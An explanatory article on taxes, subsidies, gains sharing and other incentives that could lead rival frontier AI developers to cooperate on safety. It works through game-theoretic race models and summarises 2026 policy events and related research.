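# Taxes, subsidies and other incentives for AI developers to collaborate

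## What collaboration between AI developers means and why rivals avoid it

Incentives for AI developers to collaborate are uses of public money and law that encourage competing AI companies to work together on safety. They include tax credits, taxes, subsidies, purchasing contracts, prizes and relief from competition law. Governments have used most of these in other industries, but for AI they are still largely proposals. The companies concerned are frontier developers, which build AI systems at or near the highest current level of capability. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI.

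The first developer to release a better AI system can win customers, scarce engineers and a lead that rivals struggle to close. It keeps those gains, but if it skipped tests to release first and the system causes damage, much of the harm falls on people who were never its customers. Each developer therefore has reason to put more into capability research (work that makes AI systems able to do more) and less into safety research (work that makes them less likely to cause harm, whether by accident, misuse or aims of their own) than all developers together would prefer.

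### Externalities, spillovers and collective action

In economics, an externality is a cost or benefit of a firm's action that falls on others and does not appear in the firm's own accounts. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) uses the example of faulty car brakes, drawing on a 2018 Volkswagen recall of more than 8,000 vehicles. Faulty brakes can hurt the driver, who is a customer and can sue or buy another make next time, but they can also hurt a pedestrian who had no part in the sale. A carmaker that considers only its customers will spend too little on protecting pedestrians.

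A spillover is the part of one firm's research results that its rivals can use without paying. If a restaurant spends a year perfecting a dish and a rival copies it within a month, diners benefit, but the first restaurant paid for all the work and may not do it again. Safety research has the same problem. A good test for dangerous behaviour is useful to every developer, so each would rather somebody else paid for it.

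In a collective action problem, everyone in a group would do better if all cooperated, yet each expects to do better by not cooperating. At a concert, for example, the front row stands for a better view, the row behind has to stand too, and soon everyone is standing and sees no better than before. Askell and two colleagues, all then at OpenAI, argued that AI safety could become a problem of this kind. One company cuts its spending on safety to gain speed, which worsens its rivals' prospects, so they cut their own safety spending to keep up. The companies end up in roughly the same positions relative to one another, but with riskier products.

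Some traps of this kind should be left in place because they benefit the public. Shops in a price war would all earn more if they stopped, but their customers would lose the lower prices. Competition law, called antitrust law in the United States, exists in part to stop firms from agreeing to end such contests. With polluting factories, by contrast, the public suffers when the firms fail to agree. A government that pays AI developers to cooperate needs to know whether their cooperation would help the public or harm it.

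Drug companies also profit from speed, but they do not race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most likely reason is that regulation, lawsuits and wary buyers already make those companies pay for most of their failures. These pressures are weaker in AI. Buyers cannot judge how safe a complex model is, and the developer may not know either. A very large accident could also cost more than the company that caused it can pay, so even a profit-minded firm with good legal advice will give too little weight to the worst cases.

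All of this assumes that being first is very valuable, which it may not be. Latecomers can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and some business research finds that they often do better than the leader. Askell and colleagues acknowledge this and present their analysis as one of the more pessimistic scenarios. Governments would need to spend less on counteracting the advantage of being first if that advantage is weaker.

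### Degrees of collaboration

Collaboration here means any arrangement in which rival developers share findings, do joint research, follow common standards or agree on how fast to develop AI. These arrangements require very different commitments from a company.

Sharing safety findings is the least demanding form of collaboration. A developer tells its rivals about a failed safeguard or a test that works, which takes some staff time and perhaps gives up a little secrecy. In joint testing, a developer lets a rival, or an evaluator that several companies trust, probe its system. In joint research, companies put people and money into a common project, often through a shared body called a research consortium. Under common standards, every company commits to the same tests or the same conditions for release, even when they are inconvenient. An agreed pace limits how fast every company moves, which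 directly affects revenue. A merger goes furthest, because it ends the rivalry. OpenAI promised something close to a merger in its 2018 charter. If a safety-conscious project came near to building artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI as capable as people across most kinds of work) before OpenAI did, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project".

An incentive that works for one of these degrees of collaboration can fail for another. Suppose, with invented figures, that documenting and releasing a safety method costs a developer $5 million. A $6 million credit, taken straight off its tax bill, would more than cover that. But if the same developer were asked to delay for three months a product that would earn $500 million a month, it could lose up to $1.5 billion, and the credit would cover less than 1% of that amount. Conversely, a promised share of the winner's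 profits might make a company less worried about coming second, but it does not directly pay anyone for the tedious work of writing up a test so that a competitor can run it.

Cooperating on safety does not require companies to stop competing on everything else. Carmakers that all fit seat belts still fight over customers.

### Five factors that make cooperation likelier

Much of the later discussion starts from a simple game that Askell and colleagues set out. Two developers each choose whether to keep up an acceptable level of investment in safety ("cooperate") or let it slip ("defect"). For either of them there are four possible results:

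- *a*: both cooperate.
- *b*: it cooperates and the rival does not.
- *c*: it defects while the rival cooperates.
- *d*: both defect.

Let *p* be the probability it gives to the rival's cooperating. Cooperation is then the rational choice when

*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b* > *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *d*.

Each of the five factors corresponds to one of the letters. High trust means a large *p*. Shared upside means that mutual cooperation is worth a lot (a high *a*). Low exposure means that a company doesn't lose much by being the only one to behave well (a *b* that is not too low). Low advantage means that a company gains little from exploiting a careful rival (a low *c*), and shared downside means that mutual neglect hurts both companies badly (a low *d*).

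Trust rises and falls with the other four factors. If a company sees that its rival now has more reason to cooperate, it will expect the rival to do so, which gives it more reason to cooperate itself. Likewise, if one company's reasons to cooperate weaken, its rival's can weaken too. Cooperation is also harder when two developers are nearly level, because a small saving on safety may then decide who leads, which raises *c*. Formal models of such races reach similar conclusions.

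The game leaves out a lot, as Askell and colleagues acknowledge. Cooperation is a matter of degree, a company can neglect safety without deciding to, and it may be hard to tell whether a rival has kept its word. But real companies deal with each other repeatedly, which gives them a chance to punish bad faith, so a single round of the game probably makes cooperation look harder than it is.

### The calls to slow down in 2026

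On July 28, 2026, more than 1,200 employees of AI developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development should that become necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). A week later the count had passed 1,300 (Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, 2026). The signatories acknowledged that no single lab could realistically slow down alone. The headline of Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their situation to the textbook game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters that the company had helped shape the statement's wording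 and that he had discussed the need for pacing with the White House.

The statement was a call for the means to slow development later. In September, an Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning about the danger to humanity, and within days several heads of rival companies said that development itself should slow. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set out a plan in an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". The Associated Press summarised it in a story that ABC News published as *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

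The plan ranges from small commitments to very demanding ones. Amodei proposed that frontier developers give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with desks, badges and company laptops, and committed Anthropic to this whether or not others followed. He also wanted developers to settle common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with help from the United States and other democracies. Among possible agreements with authoritarian states, he considered a ban on a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, the most feasible. An agreement to test models before release would be harder to reach, and a "speed limit" on AI systems that develop improved versions of themselves would be harder still.

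Altman almost immediately called the evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same, but the limit on speed drew no comparable pledge. He welcomed a federal framework of safety standards, though he said his company need not wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. Bringing in evaluators is inexpensive, and it does the most to build trust, because a rival has more reason to believe an outsider with access to the company than a press release.

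The Associated Press listed the obstacles to a coordinated slowdown: competition at home and abroad, the profit motive, and opposition from President Trump. Anthropic and OpenAI were both heading for potentially record share offerings, though OpenAI had put its own off beyond 2026. The White House did not want to lose its lead over China. Amodei answered that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage. In the terms of the game, he was claiming that *b* is not so bad. Sceptics have most reason to question this claim, because it depends on how far behind the rivals are and whether they slow down too. Askell and colleagues note that a leader with a wide margin has less reason to trade safety for speed. Trump instead treated America's lead as a reason not to cooperate. Asked about working with China, he said, "we're leading. Why would I want to do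 anything?" (NPR, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026).

### What the White House Accord commits companies to

On September 29, 2026 Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the term his administration had adopted for AI. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI signed as developers, along with the chip maker Nvidia. The text, headed "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", asks for four layers of control, which webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes closely:

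- Each company monitors the capabilities and alignment of its models (alignment meaning, roughly, that they act as their makers intend) during training and deployment, with attention to cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also makes sure that they do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes what does not.
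- An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives the reports of all these people and oversees the repairs.

The accord involves almost no collaboration. The signatories wrote that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", so under the four layers each company looks after itself. Their only joint commitment is to meet regularly and draw up safety standards and best practices as models improve. This places the accord at the common-standards degree, though it is more exactly a promise to discuss common standards. As reported, it contains no duty to share findings, no joint research and no agreed pace. The auditors report to the company's own board, so unless the company publishes the results, its rivals learn little from them and have little more reason to trust it.

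Nothing happens to a company that ignores the accord. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, pointed out that it creates no new regulatory requirements, although the signatories allowed that it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time. Trump called it "morally binding", but Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no announced means of enforcement. Several of the practices were already in place at the signing companies, according to Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*. For those practices, the accord's additionality, the extent to which it brings about activity that would not have happened without it, looks close to zero.

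Askell and colleagues compare two older schemes of self-regulation, the American chemical industry's Responsible Care programme and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which the nuclear industry inspects plants and spreads good practice. Observers generally consider the nuclear scheme more successful. One likely reason is its agreement with a government regulator that can monitor it and impose real penalties. In this respect, the accord looks more like the chemical programme.

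Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the accord "a start", and it may be one. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society told NPR that reducing the risks requires liability, regulation and a change in the "race dynamics" whose harms fall on the public. In the game, changing those dynamics means changing the developers' payoffs.

### Which payoff each instrument changes

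The letters are those of the game above, seen from one developer's side.

| Instrument | How it works | Payoff it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Tax credit | Takes part of the cost of safety research off the tax bill | Raises *a* and *b*: careful work costs less whatever the rival does |
| Tax | Charges a developer for harm, or for something that goes with harm | Lowers *c* and *d*: haste costs more |
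| Subsidy | Pays for research or equipment, sometimes only if rivals take part together | Raises *a*; raises *b* too if a company can claim it alone |
| Gains sharing | The developer that wins passes part of its profits to rivals or the public | Lowers *c*; raises *b* if the money goes to rivals |
| Shared liability | Every developer pays part of the damage that any one of them causes | Lowers *d* most; lowers *c*, but also *b*, since a careful company pays for a careless one |
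| Public purchasing | The government buys only from developers that meet a safety condition | Raises *a* and *b*, *b* most where one company qualifies alone |
| Prize | Pays for a result, such as a published safety method | Raises *a* and *b*, but only for a developer that expects to win |
| Legal protection | Shields agreed forms of cooperation from competition law | Raises *a*: the legal risk arises only when rivals do agree |

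## How a change in payoffs turns a race into cooperation

A small game with invented numbers shows how strong each incentive must be to change a developer's behaviour. Two firms are building the same AI system, and each chooses to be Fast or Careful. The first to finish earns 100 and the other earns nothing. If both make the same choice, each wins half the time, but a Fast firm beats a Careful rival 80% of the time. Each Fast firm also adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a disaster, which would leave both firms with nothing.

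On average, the firms earn:

- Both Careful: 0.5 × 100 = 50 each.
- Fast against Careful: 0.9 × 0.8 × 100 = 72 for the Fast firm and 0.9 × 0.2 × 100 = 18 for the Careful one.
- Both Fast: 0.8 × 0.5 × 100 = 40 each.

In the letters of the earlier game, *a* is 50, *b* is 18, *c* is 72 and *d* is 40.

A firm earns 22 more by being Fast, whatever its rival does. It earns 72 instead of 50 against a Careful rival, and 40 instead of 18 against a Fast one. Both firms therefore choose Fast and earn 40 each, although each would have earned 50 if both had been Careful. Trust cannot fix this, because even a firm that is certain its rival will be Careful earns more by being Fast. The outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither firm gains by changing its own choice alone.

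A firm that switches to Fast against a Careful rival gains 22. Its chance of winning rises from 50% to 80%, which is worth 30, but the added risk of disaster reduces that gain by 8. Its rival loses 32, which is an externality.

### Five instruments applied to the game

A flat tax on profits doesn't change which option a firm chooses. At a rate of 30%, the four payoffs shrink to 35, 12.6, 50.4 and 28, and Fast still earns 15.4 more than Careful. At 90% the gap is only 2.2, but Fast still earns more. To change a firm's choice, a tax has to treat the two options differently.

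Any charge above 22 on Fast firms makes Careful the better choice whatever the rival does. With a charge of 25, a Fast firm gets 47 against a Careful rival, while a Careful firm would get 50. Against a Fast rival, it gets 15, while a Careful firm would get 18. Economists call this a corrective, or Pigouvian, tax, because it makes a firm pay for harm it imposes on others. The tax would raise no money once it worked, since nobody would be Fast. The difficulty is telling a Fast firm from a Careful one before anything goes wrong. If the government catches only half of the Fast firms, the charge has to exceed 44.

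Paying each Careful firm more than 22, whatever its rival does, would have the same effect on choices. But the government would pay both firms, so the policy would cost more than 44 every time.

Suppose the government instead pays each firm a bonus of 25, but only if both are Careful. Two Careful firms now get 75 each, and a firm that expects caution from its rival has no reason to race for 72. A firm that expects its rival to race still prefers 40 to 18. The game now has two stable outcomes, both Careful and both Fast, and trust decides between them. With *p* again standing for a firm's trust in its rival, Careful is the better choice when

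75*p* + 18(1 − *p*) > 72*p* + 40(1 − *p*),

which means that *p* must be above 88%. In general *p* has to exceed 22 divided by the bonus, so a bonus of 44 brings the required trust down to 50%. Any subsidy that rivals can claim only together has this weakness: it does little for a firm that doubts its rival.

Under gains sharing, the winner gives a share *s* of the 100 prize to the loser. Two firms that make the same choice still average 50 each if both are Careful and 40 if both are Fast, because each is as likely to pay as to receive. A lone Fast firm wins 72% of the time and loses to its rival 18% of the time (the remaining 10% is disaster), so it pays its rival 54*s* on average, net of what it receives. Careful becomes the better choice once 54*s* exceeds the 22 that a firm would otherwise gain by choosing Fast, which happens when the winner gives up more than about 41% of the prize.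 The money has to go to the rival, because paying the same share to the public would amount to a flat profits tax, and both firms would still choose Fast.

The profits tax can still stop the race if it is combined with another cost. Suppose a disaster also costs each firm 100, which it cannot deduct from its taxable profits. Being Fast adds 10 percentage points to the risk of disaster, and therefore an expected loss of 10. This cuts the gain from racing from 22 to 12, which is not enough to stop the race. A tax at rate *t* shrinks the original gain to 22(1 − *t*) but leaves the expected loss at 10, so Careful is the better choice once the tax is above 55%. If firms could deduct the loss, the tax would shrink it too, and they would go back to racing.

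| Instrument | Both Careful | Careful against Fast | Fast against Careful | Both Fast | Stable outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 18 | 72 | 40 | Both Fast |
| 30% profits tax | 35 | 12.6 | 50.4 | 28 | Both Fast |
| Charge of 25 on Fast | 50 | 18 | 47 | 15 | Both Careful |
| Bonus of 25 if both are Careful | 75 | 18 | 72 | 40 | Both Careful or both Fast |
| Winner gives half the prize to the loser | 50 | 45 | 45 | 40 | Both Careful |
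| 60% profits tax, and a disaster costs each firm 100 | 20 | −2.8 | 18.8 | −4 | Both Careful |

### Enmity between rivals

The two-firm game simplifies a model that Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published in 2016, which is the basis for most later work on AI races. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the model to study gains sharing. Each of several teams has a level of capability, which is how quickly it could build the system if it took no precautions. Each team then chooses a level of safety, which slows it down. The team that is fastest after this slowdown wins, and it avoids disaster with a probability equal to its level of safety.

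What a team gets from losing depends on a number called enmity, *e*. A team that loses a race which ends safely still receives 1 − *e* of what the winner gets. With *e* at 0 it does not mind who wins, and with *e* at 1 a rival's safe victory is as bad for it as a disaster. If *S* is the expected level of safety, a team that is one of *n* equally likely winners can expect

(1/*n*) × *S* + ((*n* − 1)/*n*) × (1 − *e*) × *S*.

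The two-firm game has an enmity of 1, since the loser gets nothing. If the winner gives the loser half the prize, enmity falls to 0.

Enmity determines how much safety the leader can maintain and still win. Suppose that each unit of safety reduces a team's speed by one unit and that every team knows the others' capability. The runner-up will cut its own safety to overtake the leader, but only until winning a dangerous race is worth no more to it than losing a safer one. It reaches that point when its safety is 1 − *e* times the leader's. To stay ahead, the leader needs a head start that covers the difference, which is *e* times the leader's safety. If full safety is 1, a leader with a head start of 0.3 can maintain a safety level of only 0.3 when enmity is 1, but 0.6 when enmity is 0.5. So governments could make such a race safer by making defeat less bad for the losers, even if they cannot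 slow anyone down.

### More rivals and more resources

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they develop artificial general intelligence (AGI). In this model, when the same total resources are split among more firms, more goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

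Above a critical number of firms, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. The same can happen in the two-firm game if a disaster costs each firm 210 on top of the lost prize. Two Fast firms now expect to lose 2 each. A firm that switches to Careful alone expects to lose 3, because its rival may still cause a disaster, so it keeps racing. Two Careful firms would still earn 50 each, but either could get 51 by switching to Fast. Dziuda gives the same reason for racing in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, saying that firms race "because other firms are racing" and that a catastrophe would hit them whether they took part or not.

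*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents an extreme version, a two-player race with a "cancellation effect". A catastrophe would ruin both players no matter who caused it, so the risk counts equally against racing and waiting and doesn't affect the choice between them. The model takes as given the rate at which players learn to make AI safe, and assumes it is the same for both, so it leaves out much of what a subsidy for safety research is supposed to change.

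The effect of subsidies also depends on the critical number of firms. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer. Below the critical number, it can also make the outcome safer because firms spend some of the resources on safety, but above that number it makes the outcome more dangerous. A government that subsidised or restricted resources without knowing which case it faced could increase the risk it meant to reduce. Dziuda favours limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, though customers would lose some of the benefits of competition.

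### When firms slow down unaided

Real developers can watch each other and adjust. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can do this and ask when self-interest alone would make them slow down. Each firm can change its speed at any moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and society's preparations, rises at a constant rate *g* between 0 and 1. Once the leading firm's capability passes the threshold, a disaster can happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits. A firm's profit grows with its own capability at a rate α and shrinks with its rival's at a lower rate β.

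The outcome depends on the "effective hazard", a single figure for how dangerous it is to race ahead from the threshold:

- Below (1 − *g*)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium, and two firms level at the threshold cannot keep to a safe pace.
- Between that value and (1 − *g*)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- Above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is an equilibrium and a permanent race is not.

With α at 2, β at 1 and *g* at one half, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh work through a case between them, with an effective hazard of 0.9. A leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing gets 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit, against 0.3448 if it races too. It therefore races, though both firms would be better off if both slowed down. As with the bonus of 25, each firm needs a reason to expect restraint from the other. A government may not have to change the payoffs in this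 middle range if it can make the firms' promises to slow down believable.

In this model, subsidies for safety research make racing less attractive as well as less dangerous, because they make the threshold rise faster. If the hazard above the threshold is constant, raising *g* from 0.5 to 0.75 halves both cutoffs, to 0.25 and 0.5, so a hazard of 0.6, which previously allowed a race, now rules one out.

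The result for low hazards is less comforting because the model counts only the profits that the firms would lose. A disaster that would be terrible for the public could still be too unlikely, or cost the firms too little, to slow them down. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms bore some of society's losses, which is the purpose of liability.

Secrecy makes pacing harder because AI developers have internal models that outsiders do not see until release. If each firm sees its rival's progress only after a fixed delay, a firm that breaks the agreement can race for that long before anyone responds, and gain a lasting lead. With a delay of six months and *g* at one half, the lead equals three months of work at full speed. Pacing survives any delay if the hazard is high enough, but at middling hazards, where the agreement depends on the threat of a renewed race,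 it survives only if the delay is short enough.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that placing outside evaluators, such as the research group METR, inside the companies could shorten the delay. This is a strong argument for the part of Amodei's plan that Altman accepted at once, as long as rivals learn what the evaluators see.

### How large each motive to race might be

Developers might hurry because they want their profits sooner, because others bear part of the danger, or because they want to beat their rivals. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, puts a figure on each. In the model, three developers decide how much of their compute (the computing power used to train, run and study AI systems) to spend on capability research. The period in question runs from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.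 Going slower gives safety knowledge time to build up. Gan asks how much an extra month of delay would have to reduce the danger before a developer would accept it, and calls the answer the developer's hurdle:

*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π.

Here *N* is the number of developers, *r* is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much an earlier arrival improves the odds of winning, and π is the share of the industry's final value that goes to the winner as a prize. With three developers, *r* at 0.25%, κ at 0.075 and π at one half, the hurdle has three parts:

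- Discounting, 0.25% a month: later profits are worth less.
- Shared hazard, 0.50%: each developer counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds.
- The contest, 7.5%: each month gained takes winning chances from rivals.

Together they come to about 8.3% a month, 33 times the hurdle under a common rule that binds all three developers. Racing developers get through the period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. The common rule that maximizes their joint profits lengthens the period to 69 months and lowers the chance to 6%, with only 0.06% of compute going to capability research. A common rule that may delay arrival by no more than a year lowers the chance only to 47%.

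In Gan's formula, a flat tax on everything the developers earn does not change π, as in the two-firm game, but a tax on the winner's prize alone lowers it. The prize in Gan's baseline is three times as large as the value each developer keeps without it, so a tax that took two thirds of the prize would reduce π from 50% to 25%. The chance of catastrophe in the model would then fall from 75% to 49%. In practice, it would be hard to separate the profits a developer earns by being first from those it earns by having a good product.

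One developer's restraint achieves much less than a common rule. If one of the three slows to the coordinated pace, its rivals cut capability research from 50% to 35% of their compute, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. That reduction is 27% of what the same rule would achieve if it bound everyone. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about a single firm's credible commitment to caution, which in their model leads its competitors to slow down too. In Gan's model, rivals' response depends on the size of the prize, and they may speed up.

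Developers' responses also offset part of the benefit of compulsory safety spending. When Gan raises every developer's safety share from 5% to 25% of compute, developers respond by putting 75% into capability research, and the risk falls only to 54%. Gan therefore expects the White House Accord to reduce some risk through its audits but not to slow the race.

If every developer published its capability findings immediately, nobody could get ahead, and in the model all of them would slow to the coordinated pace. In practice, developers publish late and leave things out, and foreign rivals can also read what they publish. Publishing safety findings, the cheapest form of collaboration, does not end the race in this way.

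These sizes depend on Gan's assumptions. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then chose κ so that the developers would spend half their compute on capability research. Because Gan assumes that discounting and shared hazard are small, the contest had to supply the rest of the motive to race. The results also depend on the starting risk. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule when the risk is 75%, but 69% when it is 25%. If Gan averages over the order in which the motives are removed, those figures fall to 65% and 44%. Below a risk of about 12%, no value of κ reproduces the assumed race. Surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites have medians of 5% to 10%, though they do not assume such a rapid takeoff. The model makes a good case that rivalry matters, but a weaker case that it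 matters more than everything else.

### Rewards or penalties

Rewards and penalties can produce the same choice in the two-firm game, but they fail differently when a government misjudges the danger. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) compares the two in a race of many rounds. A team can take precautions, at a cost, or skip them and move faster. A team that wins after skipping them may still lose everything. Teams tend to copy whichever strategy has been earning more.

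If skipping precautions makes a team 50% faster, the need for an incentive depends on the risk of losing everything. Below 33%, the teams as a group do better by taking the risk. Above 78%, they choose safety without an incentive. Between those values, they would all be better off working safely but tend towards unsafe work, so an incentive is needed only in this range.

The incentives in this model come from other teams. A safe team can slow down an unsafe rival, for instance by reporting misconduct or refusing to collaborate, but this penalty also slows the safe team. It can also reward a safe rival by sharing knowledge or staff, which speeds the rival up. In the middle range of risk, penalties usually reduce unsafe work at least as well as rewards do, even when they are inefficient. Rewards do better only when they slow the giver considerably and speed up the recipient by far more. But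 when the risk is low, an efficient penalty also stops fast work that would benefit the group, and rewards do not. Han and colleagues conclude that rewards are the safer choice when the risk is unknown, and that penalties suit technologies already known to be dangerous, such as new aircraft.

A charge of 35 in the two-firm game, for example, would make both firms Careful even if speed carried no danger, so customers would wait longer with no gain in safety. But the advice to prefer rewards depends on who a failure hurts. In this model, it hurts only the team that took the risk. If it also hurt outsiders, haste would stop being worthwhile at a lower level of risk, and the case for penalties would be stronger.

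### People and language models in the same race

All of these models assume that players follow their payoffs. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave. They recruited participants online, paired them up and asked each to play a company in a race. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and also paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player in front won 100, or half that in a tie, but could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose with the proportion of Unsafe choices, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The main analysis covers 338 participants.

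Neither of the researchers' two preregistered predictions held. Players facing a maximum risk of 90% did not choose Unsafe significantly less often than those facing 60%, and a player's general taste for risk did not predict the choice either. In a model of the same game at its standard settings, Unsafe play drops from 98% to 2% as the maximum risk rises from 60% to 90%. Real players showed no such switch, so a penalty slightly above the theoretical threshold may change far fewer decisions than the model predicts.

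The clearest pattern in how each race unfolded was that players imitated their rivals. Among players who were level in the race and had just played Safe, a rival's Unsafe move raised the odds of an Unsafe reply by 80% to 90%.

The evidence on falling behind, which gave the study its title, is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead reduced a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, so players who were behind took more risks. This effect was only just statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction. Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned these comparisons in advance, and they warn against reading them as cause and effect. The results justify testing whether support for laggards makes a race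 safer, but are too weak to justify paying for that support yet.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) tested seven commercial language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, on the same game. Over the first five rounds, human players chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The models ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 33%. Human play also varied much more. The researchers sorted the play into eleven patterns, and humans showed all eleven, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three.

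In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano took more risks when it was behind, in line with the human study. When the researchers described the company's executive as more tolerant of risk, the leaders took more risks than the players behind them. In a separate check, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the current state of the race only 37% of the time, so its moves could look strategic even when it had misread the game. Simulated players may help researchers try out a design cheaply, but the choice of model and the wording of the instructions could determine the result.

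### From players to companies

A participant in such an experiment decides alone and within minutes, knowing the prize and the odds. A frontier developer has investors, a board, a public reputation and employees who may resign in protest. It can also negotiate with its rivals, sign contracts with them or buy them. These differences could make cooperation easier or harder, and the experiments cannot show which.

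The human experiment also left out harm to others, the main reason for government action, because a setback hurt only the player who suffered it. Fernández Domingos and Han recommend policies that reduce competitive pressure, but their experiment could not test this advice because it kept that pressure the same in every group.

The biggest gap for a government setting a tax or subsidy is that nobody knows the payoffs. The charge of 22 is based on a lone Fast firm winning 80% of the time. If it won 90% of the time, the charge would have to exceed 31, and if it won 60% of the time, a charge above 4 would be enough. Below about 56%, Careful would have the higher payoff even without a charge.

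## Tax credits for safety research that is shared

A government that does not know the payoffs of the race can still make safety research cheaper with a tax credit. It might take 25 cents off a developer's tax bill for every dollar the developer spends on safety research, and let the developer decide how much more to do. But nobody knows in advance how much extra research the credit will produce, and some of the money will go to research the developer would have done anyway.

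### How a research credit works

The value of a research credit depends on its qualifying costs, base, rate and refundability. The law lists the qualifying costs, such as researchers' wages and rented compute. It may also set a base, in which case the credit applies only to spending above that level. The rate is the share of that spending that comes off the tax bill. If a company makes a loss and so owes no tax, the government pays it a refundable credit in cash, but the company usually has to keep an ordinary credit for a profitable year.

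A credit is worth much more than a tax deduction of the same size, because a deduction only reduces a company's taxable profit. At the US corporate tax rate of 21%, a $10 million deduction saves $2.1 million, while a $10 million credit saves $10 million.

The United States has had a general research credit since 1981. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Research and Development (R&D) Tax Credit*, companies can choose between a regular credit of 20% and a simplified one of 14%, both of which apply only to spending above a base. The Tax Foundation, a think tank, also lists separate credits for energy research and for basic research at universities, but there is no separate credit for AI safety. Developers can claim the general credit for both capability and safety research, so it makes both cheaper without favouring safety.

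### Two proposals for AI

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Security Tax Incentive*, which the advocacy group released in March 2025, would give developers a 25% credit for research on AI security and responsible development. To claim it, a developer would have to:

- spend more on such research than it did the year before;
- publish the findings, with redactions where security requires them;
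- maintain a public safety policy that covers risk assessment, human oversight and response to incidents, among other things.

The credit would expire after ten years, partly so that Congress would have to review whether it had worked. The Treasury and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, would run it with advice from other agencies. The list of qualifying research is broad, with eight areas that include alignment and protection against attacks but also data privacy, fairness and "human-AI collaboration".

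The group wanted the credit in that year's budget reconciliation bill. Axios reported that the group would pitch the idea to Republicans, who had almost no interest in new rules on AI and might find a financial incentive easier to accept. The law Congress passed in July 2025 contained no credit for AI safety. It again let companies deduct the cost of domestic research immediately, which helps capability research at least as much as safety research.

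Eyal-Cohen and Arbel propose a broader scheme in *Racing to Safety*, a 2026 article in the SMU Law Review. They argue that AI companies spend tens to hundreds of times more on making their systems powerful than on making them safe, and that tax incentives can make safety research profitable without making capability research unprofitable. Their scheme combines a credit for safety research, a credit for buyers of safe AI products, and recapture, in which the government would take back tax benefits from developers whose systems turn out to be unsafe and spend the money on public safety research.

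The two law professors, Eyal and Arbel, also included escalating tax penalties in an earlier draft, *Tax Levers For A Safer AI Future* (2025). Doron Narotzki, a tax scholar who reviewed the draft, describes these as surcharges for preventable risks, such as deploying a system that foreseeably damages critical infrastructure. Recapture is a milder penalty because it only takes back the credit, so a careless developer could avoid it by never claiming the credit.

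In Arbel's (2026) example of the buyers' credit, from *Catalytic Regulation*, a business choosing between two AI providers might get 10% off its usage costs, through its taxes, if it picked the one with a safety certificate. The discount would also give foreign developers a reason to seek certification if they wanted American customers. Arbel admits that nobody yet has a full set of criteria for such a certificate and suggests starting with common-sense requirements and updating them once or twice a year. The article also recommends purchasing preferences and awards. The tax credit was still a proposal when Arbel wrote about it in April 2026, and does not appear to have led to a bill.

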